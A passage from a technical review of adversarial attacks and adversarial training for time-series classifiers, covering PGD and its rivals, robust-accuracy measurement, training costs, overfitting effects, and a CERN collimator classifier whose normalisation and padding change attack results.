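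Gong and Poellabauer call the problem inherent to recurrent networks, but their proof does not establish this because it leaves out the recurrent weights. It bounds each factor by the slope of the activation function, which is at most one, but the recurrent weights also multiply that slope, and large weights can make the gradient grow instead. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023) compared seven kinds of model and found the simple recurrent network and the GRU, a gated relative of the LSTM, the most vulnerable. Computing a gradient also requires the software to unroll the network over the whole series, and *TSFool* (2022) argues that this takes a lot of computation for long series.

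Recent results for LSTMs vary widely by attack. *GENADA* reports the fooling rate, the share of predictions that an attack changes, on three two-class UCR datasets with budgets between 0.3 and 0.4. On PowerCons, which contains household power readings, ten steps of iterative FGSM changed 11.3% of an LSTM's predictions, while a single FGSM step changed 36.1%. A second network trained to generate attacks changed 67.4%. Testing with only the ten-step attack would have overstated the LSTM's robustness.

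Series length cannot be the whole explanation. PowerCons series have 144 values and GunPoint series have 150, yet the same ten-step attack changed 82.0% of an LSTM's predictions on GunPoint. When a one-step attack beats an iterative one, it suggests that the iterative attack has poor settings or poor gradients. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* also found FGSM stronger than its iterative attacks, so its robustness figures warrant the same caution.

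### Attacks that beat plain PGD on time series

Several newer attacks are designed for signals, and some succeed more often than PGD. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, tested five networks on all 128 UCR datasets. They compared PGD with SWAP, which tries to exchange the probabilities of the classifier's first and second choices, and with a version of SWAP that has an added term to push the alteration towards high frequencies. The table shows the average success rates.

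| Network | PGD | SWAP | SWAP with frequency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 64.8% | 73.6% | 73.8% |
| LSTM-FCN | 63.9% | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| MACNN | 51.3% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| ResNet18 | 86.9% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| TS2V | 50.8% | 65.1% | 65.3% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from targeting the second most likely class. The frequency term adds at most 1.4 points to the success rate, though it makes the perturbations smaller. This agrees with Croce and Hein's finding on images that the attack's objective can matter more than its step rule. The gap may also overstate PGD's weakness, because Li and colleagues describe PGD as choosing its target class at random, while the standard version moves away from the true label.

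SFAttack, introduced in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), also aims at a similar class. It concentrates the alteration on the stretch of signal that best separates the classes and removes its low frequencies. It had a higher success rate than PGD in six of nine combinations of dataset and classifier. On a set of speech sounds, for example, it reached 90.1% against PGD's 85.0% for one convolutional network. But the PGD used was an L2 version, and the reported alterations have L2 norms between about 5 and 24 although the stated budget is 0.25, so it is unclear how tightly the budget constrained each attack.

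*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports a different ranking. In one comparison on the LowVar dataset, PGD had a success rate of 84.6% and SFAttack 78.1%. On a second dataset, another attack, BlackTreeS, had a success rate of 51.8%, followed by PGD at 50.2% and SFAttack at 46.0%.

GENADA's learned attacks are also stronger only in some cases. Iterative FGSM had the highest fooling rate in six of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, even though the paper reports GENADA's best result across several generator networks. The main advantage of a learned attack is speed, since it needs no gradients from the classifier after training.

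PGD failed most severely in forecasting. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), PGD and four attacks designed for time series all failed to worsen the predictions of SegRNN, a recurrent forecaster, on road-traffic data. Another attack did worsen them, by pooling the gradients for each moment in time across overlapping windows. Most UCR datasets contain separate recordings with no overlapping windows, so this method does not carry over directly to classifiers trained on them.

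### Measuring robust accuracy

A tester should attack using the true label and count every series the classifier gets wrong, including those it got wrong before the attack. An attack that pushes the classifier away from its predicted label can correct its mistakes, as happened on DiatomSizeReduction. A fooling rate can't replace robust accuracy, because it counts a change from a wrong answer to the right one as a successful attack.

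When an evaluation uses several restarts or attacks, a series counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. Averaging accuracy across attacks would hide how much they differ in strength. In Croce and Hein's tests, one image network had 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% accuracy under four separate attacks, but it classified only 18.5% of the images correctly under all four.

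Those four attacks make up AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled as a minimum test for new defences:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a DLR loss aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries per input

AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, lowered the published robust accuracy of 13 of 49 non-random image defences by more than 10 points. Accuracy fell much less with adversarial training, by only 3 points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack is still in use; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs it at several budgets.

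AutoAttack needs changes before it can test many signal classifiers. Its DLR loss uses the third-largest logit, and the targeted version also uses the fourth, but a FordA classifier has only two logits. A tester can replace DLR with the difference between the wrong and correct logits, whose gradient does not vanish as the network becomes more confident. The tester also has to remove the step that clips inputs to between 0 and 1, because it would set every negative value in a z-normalised signal to zero.

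Black-box attacks are a useful check because gradient masking does not affect them. On all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack did at least as well as the best gradient attack. The handwriting benchmark uses three simpler checks: the best of 100 random noise vectors, an attack that changes one value at a time, and the boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified input and moves towards the original. Because the boundary attack minimises the L2 norm, its results can exceed the L-infinity budget. The benchmark discards those results, so a failed boundary attack is weak evidence of robustness.

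Testing at several budgets exposes other faults in an attack. The handwriting benchmark uses six budgets, from 0.05 to 0.3. Robust accuracy should never rise with the budget, since every alteration allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2. If it rises, as it did for FGSM on FordA, the attack is missing some adversarial examples. At a very large budget, where the attacker can replace the whole signal, accuracy should fall to zero.

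The tester should also check that more steps make little difference. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found only a marginal drop between 100 and 1,000 steps of PGD, and cited stable results over many restarts as evidence against gradient masking. Stable results alone don't rule out gradient masking, because an attack with a zero gradient gives the same result after 1,000 steps as after one. Recording the loss at every step, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does, shows whether the attack is making progress.

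For a randomised classifier, the same paper on stochastic smoothing warns of the opposite error. If the classifier labels an unaltered series correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 60% chance of labelling it correctly ten times in a row, so ten restarts could seem to break it even if the perturbations had no effect. Croce and Hein avoid this by reporting averages over five runs.

Finally, the altered signal has to work on the system in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* reports two robust accuracies, one from the attack software and one from a full check that converts each candidate back into a sensor signal, confirms that it respects the budget, and runs it through the whole processing chain. Even the checked accuracy is only an upper bound on robustness. The sum of the weights is enough to prove that no alteration below 0.25 can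 change the four-value classifier's label, but PGD provides no such proof for a neural network.

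## Training on the perturbed signals: losses, schedules and cost

In adversarial training, PGD runs inside the training loop. Besides the attack settings, the trainer must decide how much weight to give unaltered series, when to introduce the attack, and how many attack steps to run within the computing budget.

### One training step

The basic loop is short. Here `theta` stands for the network's weights, `eps` for the budget and `alpha` for the attack's step size.

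```
for each batch of series x with labels y:
    delta = random values between -eps and eps
    repeat K times:
        g = gradient of loss(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to delta
        delta = clip(delta + alpha * sign(g), -eps, eps)
    h = gradient of loss(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to theta
    theta = theta - learning_rate * h
```

The alteration stays fixed while the weights change. This looks like a shortcut, because the worst alteration depends on the weights and would shift slightly with them. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about maxima, justifies it:

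$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

Here δ* is the worst alteration for the current weights. The theorem lets the trainer find δ* first and then treat it as a constant when differentiating. It does not strictly apply, because PGD finds δ* only approximately, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, but common network components such as ReLU units make the loss non-smooth. Mądry and colleagues answer that if PGD has found a true adversarial example, the update still lowers the loss on that example.

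Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*, derived an approximation that shows what the loop optimises. For a single step of size ε it reads:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

The last term adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Adversarial training therefore trains the classifier to have a low loss on the original series and a loss that changes little when the series changes. For the four-value classifier described earlier, the clean loss is 0.554. With a budget of 0.1, the formula predicts a loss of 0.605 under attack, and the true value is 0.607. With 0.3, it predicts 0.708, and the true value is 0.724. The error grows with the budget even in this simple case, and in a neural network it can become large enough to make training with a one-step attack fail.

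### Clean and altered series in the loss

The loop above uses only altered series. Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead trained heart-trace (ECG) classifiers on an equal mixture:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training on a mixture of clean and perturbed series minimises the average of the clean loss and the worst-case loss, so the original series still influence the weights. The mixture can cause problems in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using the mean and variance of the whole batch. AdvProp separates clean and perturbed inputs because they follow different distributions, according to *Deep learning for time series classification*. Ma and Liang's network for 12-lead recordings avoids the problem by using group normalisation,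 which computes its statistics separately for each series.

TRADES also uses both versions of the series, but compares the two predictions with each other:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f gives the class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the method, splits robust error into natural error (mistakes on clean inputs) and boundary error (correct answers that a permitted change can overturn). The first term of the loss reduces natural error. The second, weighted by 1/λ, pushes the decision boundary away from the data. PGD needs a random start here because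 the two predictions are identical at δ = 0, so the gradient is zero and the attack would stay at that point.

The table shows each loss for two hypothetical networks on a two-class problem. Both give the correct class a probability of 60% under attack, and their predictions differ only on the clean series.

| Probability of the correct class | Altered only | Equal mixture | TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | TRADES, 1/λ = 6 |
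|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% clean, 60% altered | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| 60% clean, 60% altered | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Training on altered series alone gives both networks the same loss. The equal mixture and TRADES with a weight of 1 both give a lower loss to the network that is more confident on clean data. With a weight of 6, TRADES gives a lower loss to the network that is unsure in both cases, because it heavily penalises the gap between 90% and 60%. A high weight can therefore reduce clean accuracy without any gain under attack. The handwriting benchmark measured this trade-off on real signals.

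### Adversarial examples computed once

One variant reduces computation by attacking the training set once, adding the resulting examples to it and then training as usual. In *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021) did this on 54 UCR datasets. They took ResNets already trained on clean data, computed one FGSM example for each training series, and put each series and its altered copy into the same batch. *TSFool* states the min-max problem but then similarly describes the practice as generating adversarial samples and appending them to the training set.

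With the original weights written as θ₀, the objective becomes:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\Big], \qquad \delta_0 = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta_0, x, y)\big)$$

The objective no longer includes a maximum over δ, so this is ordinary training on a dataset twice the size. The stored examples become easier to classify as the weights move away from θ₀. Suppose training changes the second weight of the four-value classifier from −0.2 to 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, the stored alteration then lowers the score by only 0.08, although a new attack could lower it by 0.12.

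Rathore and colleagues report that their networks resist both FGSM and the iterative attack BIM, but accuracy under the two attacks sometimes differs widely. On Meat, a set of spectra, the retrained network scored 98.3% under FGSM and 6.7% under BIM. On Adiac, the scores were 67.0% and 14.1%. These networks seem to have learned to recognise the pattern of FGSM's one-step perturbations. The figures may also be too favourable, since the paper describes the original network as the source of the adversarial samples in all relevant experiments. If that includes the test samples, nobody attacked the retrained networks directly.

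### Delayed attacks and rising budgets

On one of their two ECG datasets, Ma and Liang found that standard adversarial training had trouble converging. The dataset, CPSC2018, contains recordings of 6 to 60 seconds, with a few longer ones, and they had 5,905 of them for training. Their remedy was to leave out the adversarial loss for the first ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). From the 11th epoch, they included it and raised the budget in a straight line:

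$$\epsilon_t = \epsilon\,\frac{t-10}{t_{\max}-10}$$

Here t is the current epoch and t_max is the last one. Training ran for 70 epochs, so the budget was a sixtieth of its final value at epoch 11, half at epoch 40 and the full ε at epoch 70. The network first learns to classify clean signals, then trains on attacks that grow slowly enough for it to adapt.

The length of the recordings may explain why adversarial training had to be delayed on CPSC2018. After preprocessing, even a six-second recording has 24,000 values across eight leads, whereas each heartbeat in the researchers' other dataset, MIT-BIH, has 187. If the classifier were linear, an attack at the final budgets they chose could move the score by 240 times the average absolute weight on the six-second recording (budget 0.01) and by about 19 times on the heartbeat (budget 0.1). An untrained network may be unable to learn under so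 strong an attack. However, the researchers also delayed two other defences on CPSC2018, which penalise sensitivity to the input and use no adversarial examples. The difficulty may therefore come from demanding stability too early, whatever the method.

In an earlier paper on the same data, *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, Ma and Liang (2020) intended the delay to help the network converge and the rising budget to strengthen the defence. They used both parts of the schedule together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

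Anyone who copies the schedule should also scale the attack's step size with the budget. Ma and Liang give a default step of 0.01, which equals their final budget on CPSC2018 but is 60 times the budget at epoch 11. A step that large moves PGD from one end of the permitted range to the other and skips the values in between.

### Fine-tuning from a clean model

Fine-tuning extends the same idea by starting from a network that has already finished ordinary training and continuing with adversarial examples. This avoids the early period in which the network's gradients contain too little information about the classes to guide the attack. It can also save computation, because the steps that need the most computation begin only once the network can classify. Fink and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier of accelerator signals in this way.

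Fine-tuning can be long. Rathore and colleagues continued training for 1,500 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.0005 and halving it whenever the training loss had not fallen for 50 epochs. This was practical because their adversarial examples were already on disk.

### The cost of attack steps

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the series. The weight update needs another pair of passes, so a batch with K attack steps needs K + 1 pairs, compared with one in ordinary training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) worked out this count in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. The equal mixture and TRADES also process the clean series, which brings the total to about K + 2. Running the attack with R restarts raises K + 1 to RK + 1.

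| Training method | Pairs of passes per batch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| One-step attack | 2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 |
| PGD, 20 steps, equal mixture | 22 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 41 |

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports 105 seconds per epoch for seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10 images and 25 seconds for a one-step attack, close to the predicted ratio of 8 to 2. The slowdown can be smaller than predicted, probably because loading and preparing the data takes the same time whatever K is. Ma and Liang's 20-step training on CPSC2018 took about six times as long as clean training.

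The extra computation matters less for many signal datasets than for images. With 40 attack steps, an epoch on Beef's 30 training series processes the equivalent of 1,230 series, about a fiftieth of an ordinary epoch on MNIST. Computation matters more for long recordings. Ma and Liang estimated that training with 100 attack steps on CPSC2018 would take 60 hours per model, or 660 hours to find the best perturbation budget, so they used 20 steps.

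### Single-step and "free" training

Wong and colleagues cut the attack to a single FGSM step. They draw a random offset within the budget, take a step of 1.25ε from there and clip the result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training without the offset gave 0% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, while training with it and a step of ε gave 44.0%. Lengthening the step to 1.25ε raised accuracy to 46.1%, but a step of 2ε brought it back to 0%. They describe the method as equal to PGD training, although seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% in the same comparison.

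The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues keeps several attack steps without needing separate backward passes for them. A single backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the input, and the method uses both at once. It repeats each batch m times, so that the perturbation develops over m steps while the weights also change, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation level. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, against 5,418 for seven-step PGD, and robust accuracy was about the same. The saving depends on the rest of the training setup. When Wong and colleagues used a faster learning-rate schedule and lower numerical precision for all methods, free training needed 80 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy and PGD needed 10. Both took about 17 minutes, and the one-step method took 6.

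*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than 20 training methods on the same networks and data. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budget.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 s |
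| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |
| LIET, a newer one-step method | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final network. It added 6 points to PGD training for about 1% more time. The benchmark's standard settings include it for the fast methods, so it is fairer to compare LIET with the averaged version of PGD, which is half a point more robust than LIET and takes 2.7 times as long. Weight averaging would be easy to add to training on signals because it doesn't depend on the type of input.

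### Catastrophic overfitting

In one-step training, robust accuracy under PGD sometimes drops to about zero without warning, while the network continues to resist the one-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0, meaning the two had become unrelated. The training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean data. A three-step attack missed the collapse and showed robust accuracy rising to 86%. Its steps of 2/255 add up to 6/255,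 less than the budget of 8/255.

The random start delays the problem but does not remove it. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), it makes the average perturbation smaller, which keeps the attack in the region where a linear approximation of the loss is still accurate. At 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached only 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD. That budget is about 0.25 standard deviations of CIFAR-10, a little less than the 0.3 in the handwriting benchmark, so one-step training on signals at such budgets would be risky.

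Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. Pan attributes it to a drift of the weights in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does little to reverse it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that switches a network's behaviour. To catch the collapse, Wong and colleagues check PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop when it falls. Pan resets the weights to their running average, which prevented the collapse in every run of a specially designed one-step method but failed with plain FGSM training.

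No one appears to have measured catastrophic overfitting on time series. Rathore and colleagues' results on the Meat dataset look similar, with near-perfect accuracy under FGSM and almost none under BIM, but stored examples could produce the same gap without a sudden collapse. Telling the two apart would require measuring robust accuracy at each epoch, under an attack with enough steps to use the whole budget.

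### Robust overfitting

Training for too long with PGD can reduce robust test accuracy, whereas long training in ordinary deep learning rarely does much harm to test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then declined to 48.6%, although the loss on the adversarial training examples kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and affects multi-step training too.

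| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The effect is large enough to distort comparisons between methods. By keeping the best checkpoint, Rice and colleagues got a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10 from plain PGD training, slightly below the 43.4% that had made TRADES look clearly better than PGD training. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. None of the penalties on large weights or kinds of data augmentation they tried did better alone than stopping early. Their best-checkpoint results are slightly optimistic, however, because they chose the checkpoints on the test set.

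There appear to be no direct measurements of robust overfitting on time series, but there are reasons to expect it. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to networks memorising the training labels, which is easy with the few dozen series in some UCR datasets. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) found that it appears with strong training attacks but not weak ones. The usual UCR budget of 0.1 standard deviations is close to the 0.13 standard deviations at which Rice and colleagues observed it on CIFAR-10. Long schedules, such as 1,500 epochs, also leave time for robust test accuracy to decline.

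However, the largest drop in the table is on ImageNet, which has by far the most training images, so small datasets do not fully explain the drops, although the final ImageNet figure varied by almost 9 points.

Early stopping is also harder with little data. The fixed UCR splits include no validation set, so validation series must come out of an already small training set. Ma and Liang had 45 validation recordings for CPSC2018. At 60% accuracy, the standard error on 45 recordings is about 7 points, nearly as large as the whole decline on CIFAR-10. With Pan and Yao's 1,000 validation images, it is about 1.5 points. Comparing checkpoints on the same recordings removes some of this noise, but relying on a single small validation set could still lead to stopping at the wrong epoch. Averaging robust-accuracy curves over several random splits would give a steadier stopping point, and the extra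 training would take very little compute on the smallest UCR datasets.

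## How normalisation, padding and linked channels change the result

The usual adversarial training loop perturbs the values that enter the network. In a working system, software has already processed those values, for example by normalising each window of sensor readings and padding short windows to a fixed length. An attack that ignores this step can find adversarial examples that no sensor could produce. Fink and colleagues measured this error for a classifier at CERN in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*.

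### The CERN classifier

Stray particles around the beams of the Large Hadron Collider can damage the machine or heat a magnet until it stops superconducting. Crystal collimators are bent crystals that capture these particles between their atomic planes and steer them into an absorber, an effect called channelling. It works only if the crystal is almost exactly aligned with the beam. D'Andrea, Azzopardi and colleagues put the largest usable angle at the collider's top energy at 2.5 microradians, or 2.5 millimetres over a kilometre.

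To find the right orientation, operators rotate the crystal slowly while two beam-loss monitors measure radiation. When channelling begins, losses typically fall at the monitor near the crystal and rise sharply at the one near the absorber. A convolutional network classifies the latest window of both signals as channelling, no channelling, or "partial well", a weaker trapping effect that operators want to avoid. Experts labelled 1,689 windows from hundreds of scans, and the network correctly classifies 93.9% of the 296 in the test set.

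The window moves forward one reading at a time, and its length can differ between scans. According to CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC*, which describes an earlier version of the classifier, the length depends on the crystal's bending angle and how fast the crystal turns. The software z-normalises each channel of each window separately, then adds zeros on the left until every channel has 630 values.

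Fink and colleagues use adversarial attacks to search for the worst case of two ordinary disturbances, electronic noise in the monitors and fluctuations of the beam, rather than to model an intruder. A misclassification could lead operators to stop at a poor orientation or repeat a scan unnecessarily.

### Points that no signal can produce

*A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) distinguishes dataset-level normalisation, which uses one mean and standard deviation throughout, from instance-level normalisation, which computes them separately for each window. Image classifiers commonly use dataset-level normalisation. This is easy to handle in an attack because every input goes through the same subtraction and division, so an L-infinity limit on the original values is still an L-infinity limit afterwards, with a different ε. The researcher only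 has to state whether ε applies before or after normalisation. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) makes this point after attacking image networks on their preprocessed inputs, where the same ε corresponds to a different distance in the original values.

Instance-level normalisation causes a deeper problem, because altering a window also changes the mean and standard deviation that the software uses to normalise it. Let N stand for normalisation, P for padding and Z = P(N(X)) for the network's input. Fink and colleagues prove that for any window X whose channels are not constant, and for any ε > 0, there is a point Ẑ such that

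$$\|\hat Z - Z\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \hat Z \ne P(N(X')) \;\text{ for every possible window } X'$$

The proof changes a single unpadded value of Z by less than ε, which makes the channel's mean nonzero. Normalisation always produces a mean of zero, so no real signal could have led to this input.

The proposition guarantees only one such point, but in fact almost every point in the L-infinity ball is impossible. The W unpadded values of a normalised channel must satisfy two equations:

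$$\sum_{t=1}^{W} z_t = 0, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{W} z_t^2 = W$$

A random perturbation has zero probability of satisfying both conditions. Attacks on the normalised input may still be a valid test, because an input that violates the conditions might lie next to one that satisfies them and fools the network just as well. Experiments need to measure whether such neighbouring inputs exist.

Normalising the input can undo an attack. With a budget of 0.3, PGD turned the series (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0.7, −0.7, 0.7, −0.7) and changed the label. A system that normalises each series divides the altered one by its standard deviation of 0.7, which restores the original series and its label.

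A stronger attack computes the gradient through the normalisation. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the normalised values z, the gradient with respect to the raw signal x is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(g_t - \overline{g} - z_t\,\overline{gz}\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the window. The two subtracted terms remove the parts of the gradient that would shift or stretch the whole window, because normalisation cancels both. For the four-value series, one step of 0.3 along the signs of this gradient gives (0.7, −1.3, 1.3, −0.7), which scores 0.08 after normalisation. No other alteration within the budget does better, so the classifier is robust at 0.3 after all. The smallest budget that changes the label is about 0.39, compared with 0.25 without normalisation.

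Normalisation can also make a classifier more fragile, because dividing a nearly flat window by its small standard deviation magnifies a fixed amount of sensor noise.

The same issue affects the older UCR datasets, which the curators normalised in advance. An attack on these series changes the normalised values directly. Unless the researcher normalises the attacked series again, they usually could not have come from the archive's own preparation.

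### Padding and linked channels

A window of 200 readings, padded to 630 positions, has 430 padded positions in each channel. Noise cannot change the padding because it contains no measurements, but an attack on the network's input can. The CERN network averages its features over all 630 positions, so altered padding affects the result. Multiplying the altered window by a mask, with ones for readings and zeros for padding, prevents this by returning the padding to zero.

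The two channels are also linked, because both monitors respond to the same beam. A plain L-infinity limit allows an attacker to raise one channel while lowering the other, which could imitate or hide the pattern that marks channelling. Fink and colleagues therefore split the alteration at time t in channel c into a shared part and a separate part:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \epsilon_c^{\text{com}}\,u_t^{\text{com}} + \epsilon_c^{\text{ind}}\,u_{t,c}^{\text{ind}}, \qquad |u| \le 1$$

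The shared series u^com has no channel index, so it moves both channels in the same direction, while the separate series can differ between channels. In the main experiment, the shared budget is 0.10 and the separate budget is 0.02, both in standard deviations of the channel. Each value can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the alterations of the two channels cannot differ by more than 0.04. Under a plain limit of 0.12, they could differ by 0.24. At every moment of the window, the structured model allows only 31% of the pairs of alterations that the plain limit allows.

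### Running PGD through the preprocessing

Standard attack software expects one L-infinity limit on one input. Fink and colleagues meet that requirement by placing an extra layer in front of the network and attacking the layer's input, u, instead of the signal. The attack works as follows:

1. Create three auxiliary series, one shared and one for each channel, with every value between −1 and 1.
2. Multiply them by their budgets and by each channel's standard deviation in the original window, and add the result to the raw signal.
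3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the altered window and normalise it with these new values.
4. Apply the mask so that the padding stays at zero.
5. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the auxiliary series, going back through steps 4, 3 and 2.
6. Take an ordinary PGD step on the auxiliary series, clip them to between −1 and 1, and repeat from step 2.

In one formula, the layer computes the network's input from the original window x₀, with m as the mask:

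$$\hat x = x_0 + \sigma(x_0)\big(\epsilon^{\text{com}}u^{\text{com}} + \epsilon^{\text{ind}}u^{\text{ind}}\big), \qquad \text{input} = \frac{\hat x - \mu(\hat x)}{\sigma(\hat x)}\cdot m$$

Every value of u between −1 and 1 corresponds to a permitted disturbance of the real signal, so the attack always stays within the threat model. The attack library needs no changes, and another system would need only a different mask and different budgets.

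The noise is scaled by σ(x₀), so a window with a large peak receives more absolute noise than a flat one. This makes it a better model of beam fluctuations than of electronic noise. The researchers chose the budgets after analysing noise in normal recordings and describe them as a conservative upper bound.

### Reported and checked accuracy

Fink and colleagues tested how much each element matters by removing some of them and running PGD again with two common attack libraries, Foolbox and ART. They took one robust accuracy figure from the attack software. For a second figure, they converted each adversarial example back into a sensor signal and counted it only if it respected the limits and still changed the complete system's prediction.

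| Attack | Library | Robust accuracy, reported | Robust accuracy, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Full model | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their original values | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Padding open to alteration | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Plain limit on the signal, with preprocessing | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Plain limit on the normalised input, no preprocessing | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

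The last row shows the result of naively applying an attack library directly to the network. Only 28 of the 296 windows appear to withstand the attack, but the number rises to 227 after the check. Most of the apparent adversarial examples were either impossible signals or had no effect once the software normalised them.

Checking the results afterwards does not fully repair a badly specified attack. When the attack could alter the padding, ART first reported an accuracy of 71.6%, which is too low, and the check then raised it to 91.9%, which is too high. The full attack with the same library found enough valid adversarial examples to reduce accuracy to 83.8%. The flawed attack had relied on changing the padding and missed weaknesses in the real signal. The search itself therefore has to include the preprocessing.

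The link between channels accounts for a further 12.5 percentage points, the difference between 79.4% and 66.9% in Foolbox. The check did not change the 66.9% figure, probably because it covered the mask and the limit on each channel but not the link between them. The right figure depends on the noise. The lower one applies if a fault can affect one monitor alone by 0.12 standard deviations.

Even with the full model, the result depends on the attack library. Foolbox and ART used the same PGD settings on the same problem, but their results differ by 13 windows, so ART must have missed adversarial examples that Foolbox found. The paper does not list the step size or the number of steps, and the researchers did not run a stronger attack such as AutoAttack. Their formula also counts a window as robust if its predicted label stays the same, even if that label was wrong. Counting a window as robust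 only if its label stays correct could lower the figures by up to 6 points.

A formal proof of robustness would not depend on any particular attack, but it is hard to produce for this system. Normalising each window involves a variance, a square root and a division, which many verification tools cannot bound tightly.

### Fine-tuning the classifier

Fink and colleagues then continued training the finished network on new PGD examples. The table compares the original and fine-tuned networks, with each budget in decibels, as before. The last column gives the change in accuracy as a number of test windows.

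| Shared + separate budget | Signal-to-perturbation ratio | Original network | Fine-tuned network | Windows gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 93.9% | 94.3% | 1 |
| 0.05 + 0.01 | 24 dB | 87.2% | 91.9% | 14 |
| 0.10 + 0.02 | 18 dB | 79.4% | 86.2% | 20 |
| 0.20 + 0.04 | 12 dB | 39.2% | 57.8% | 55 |

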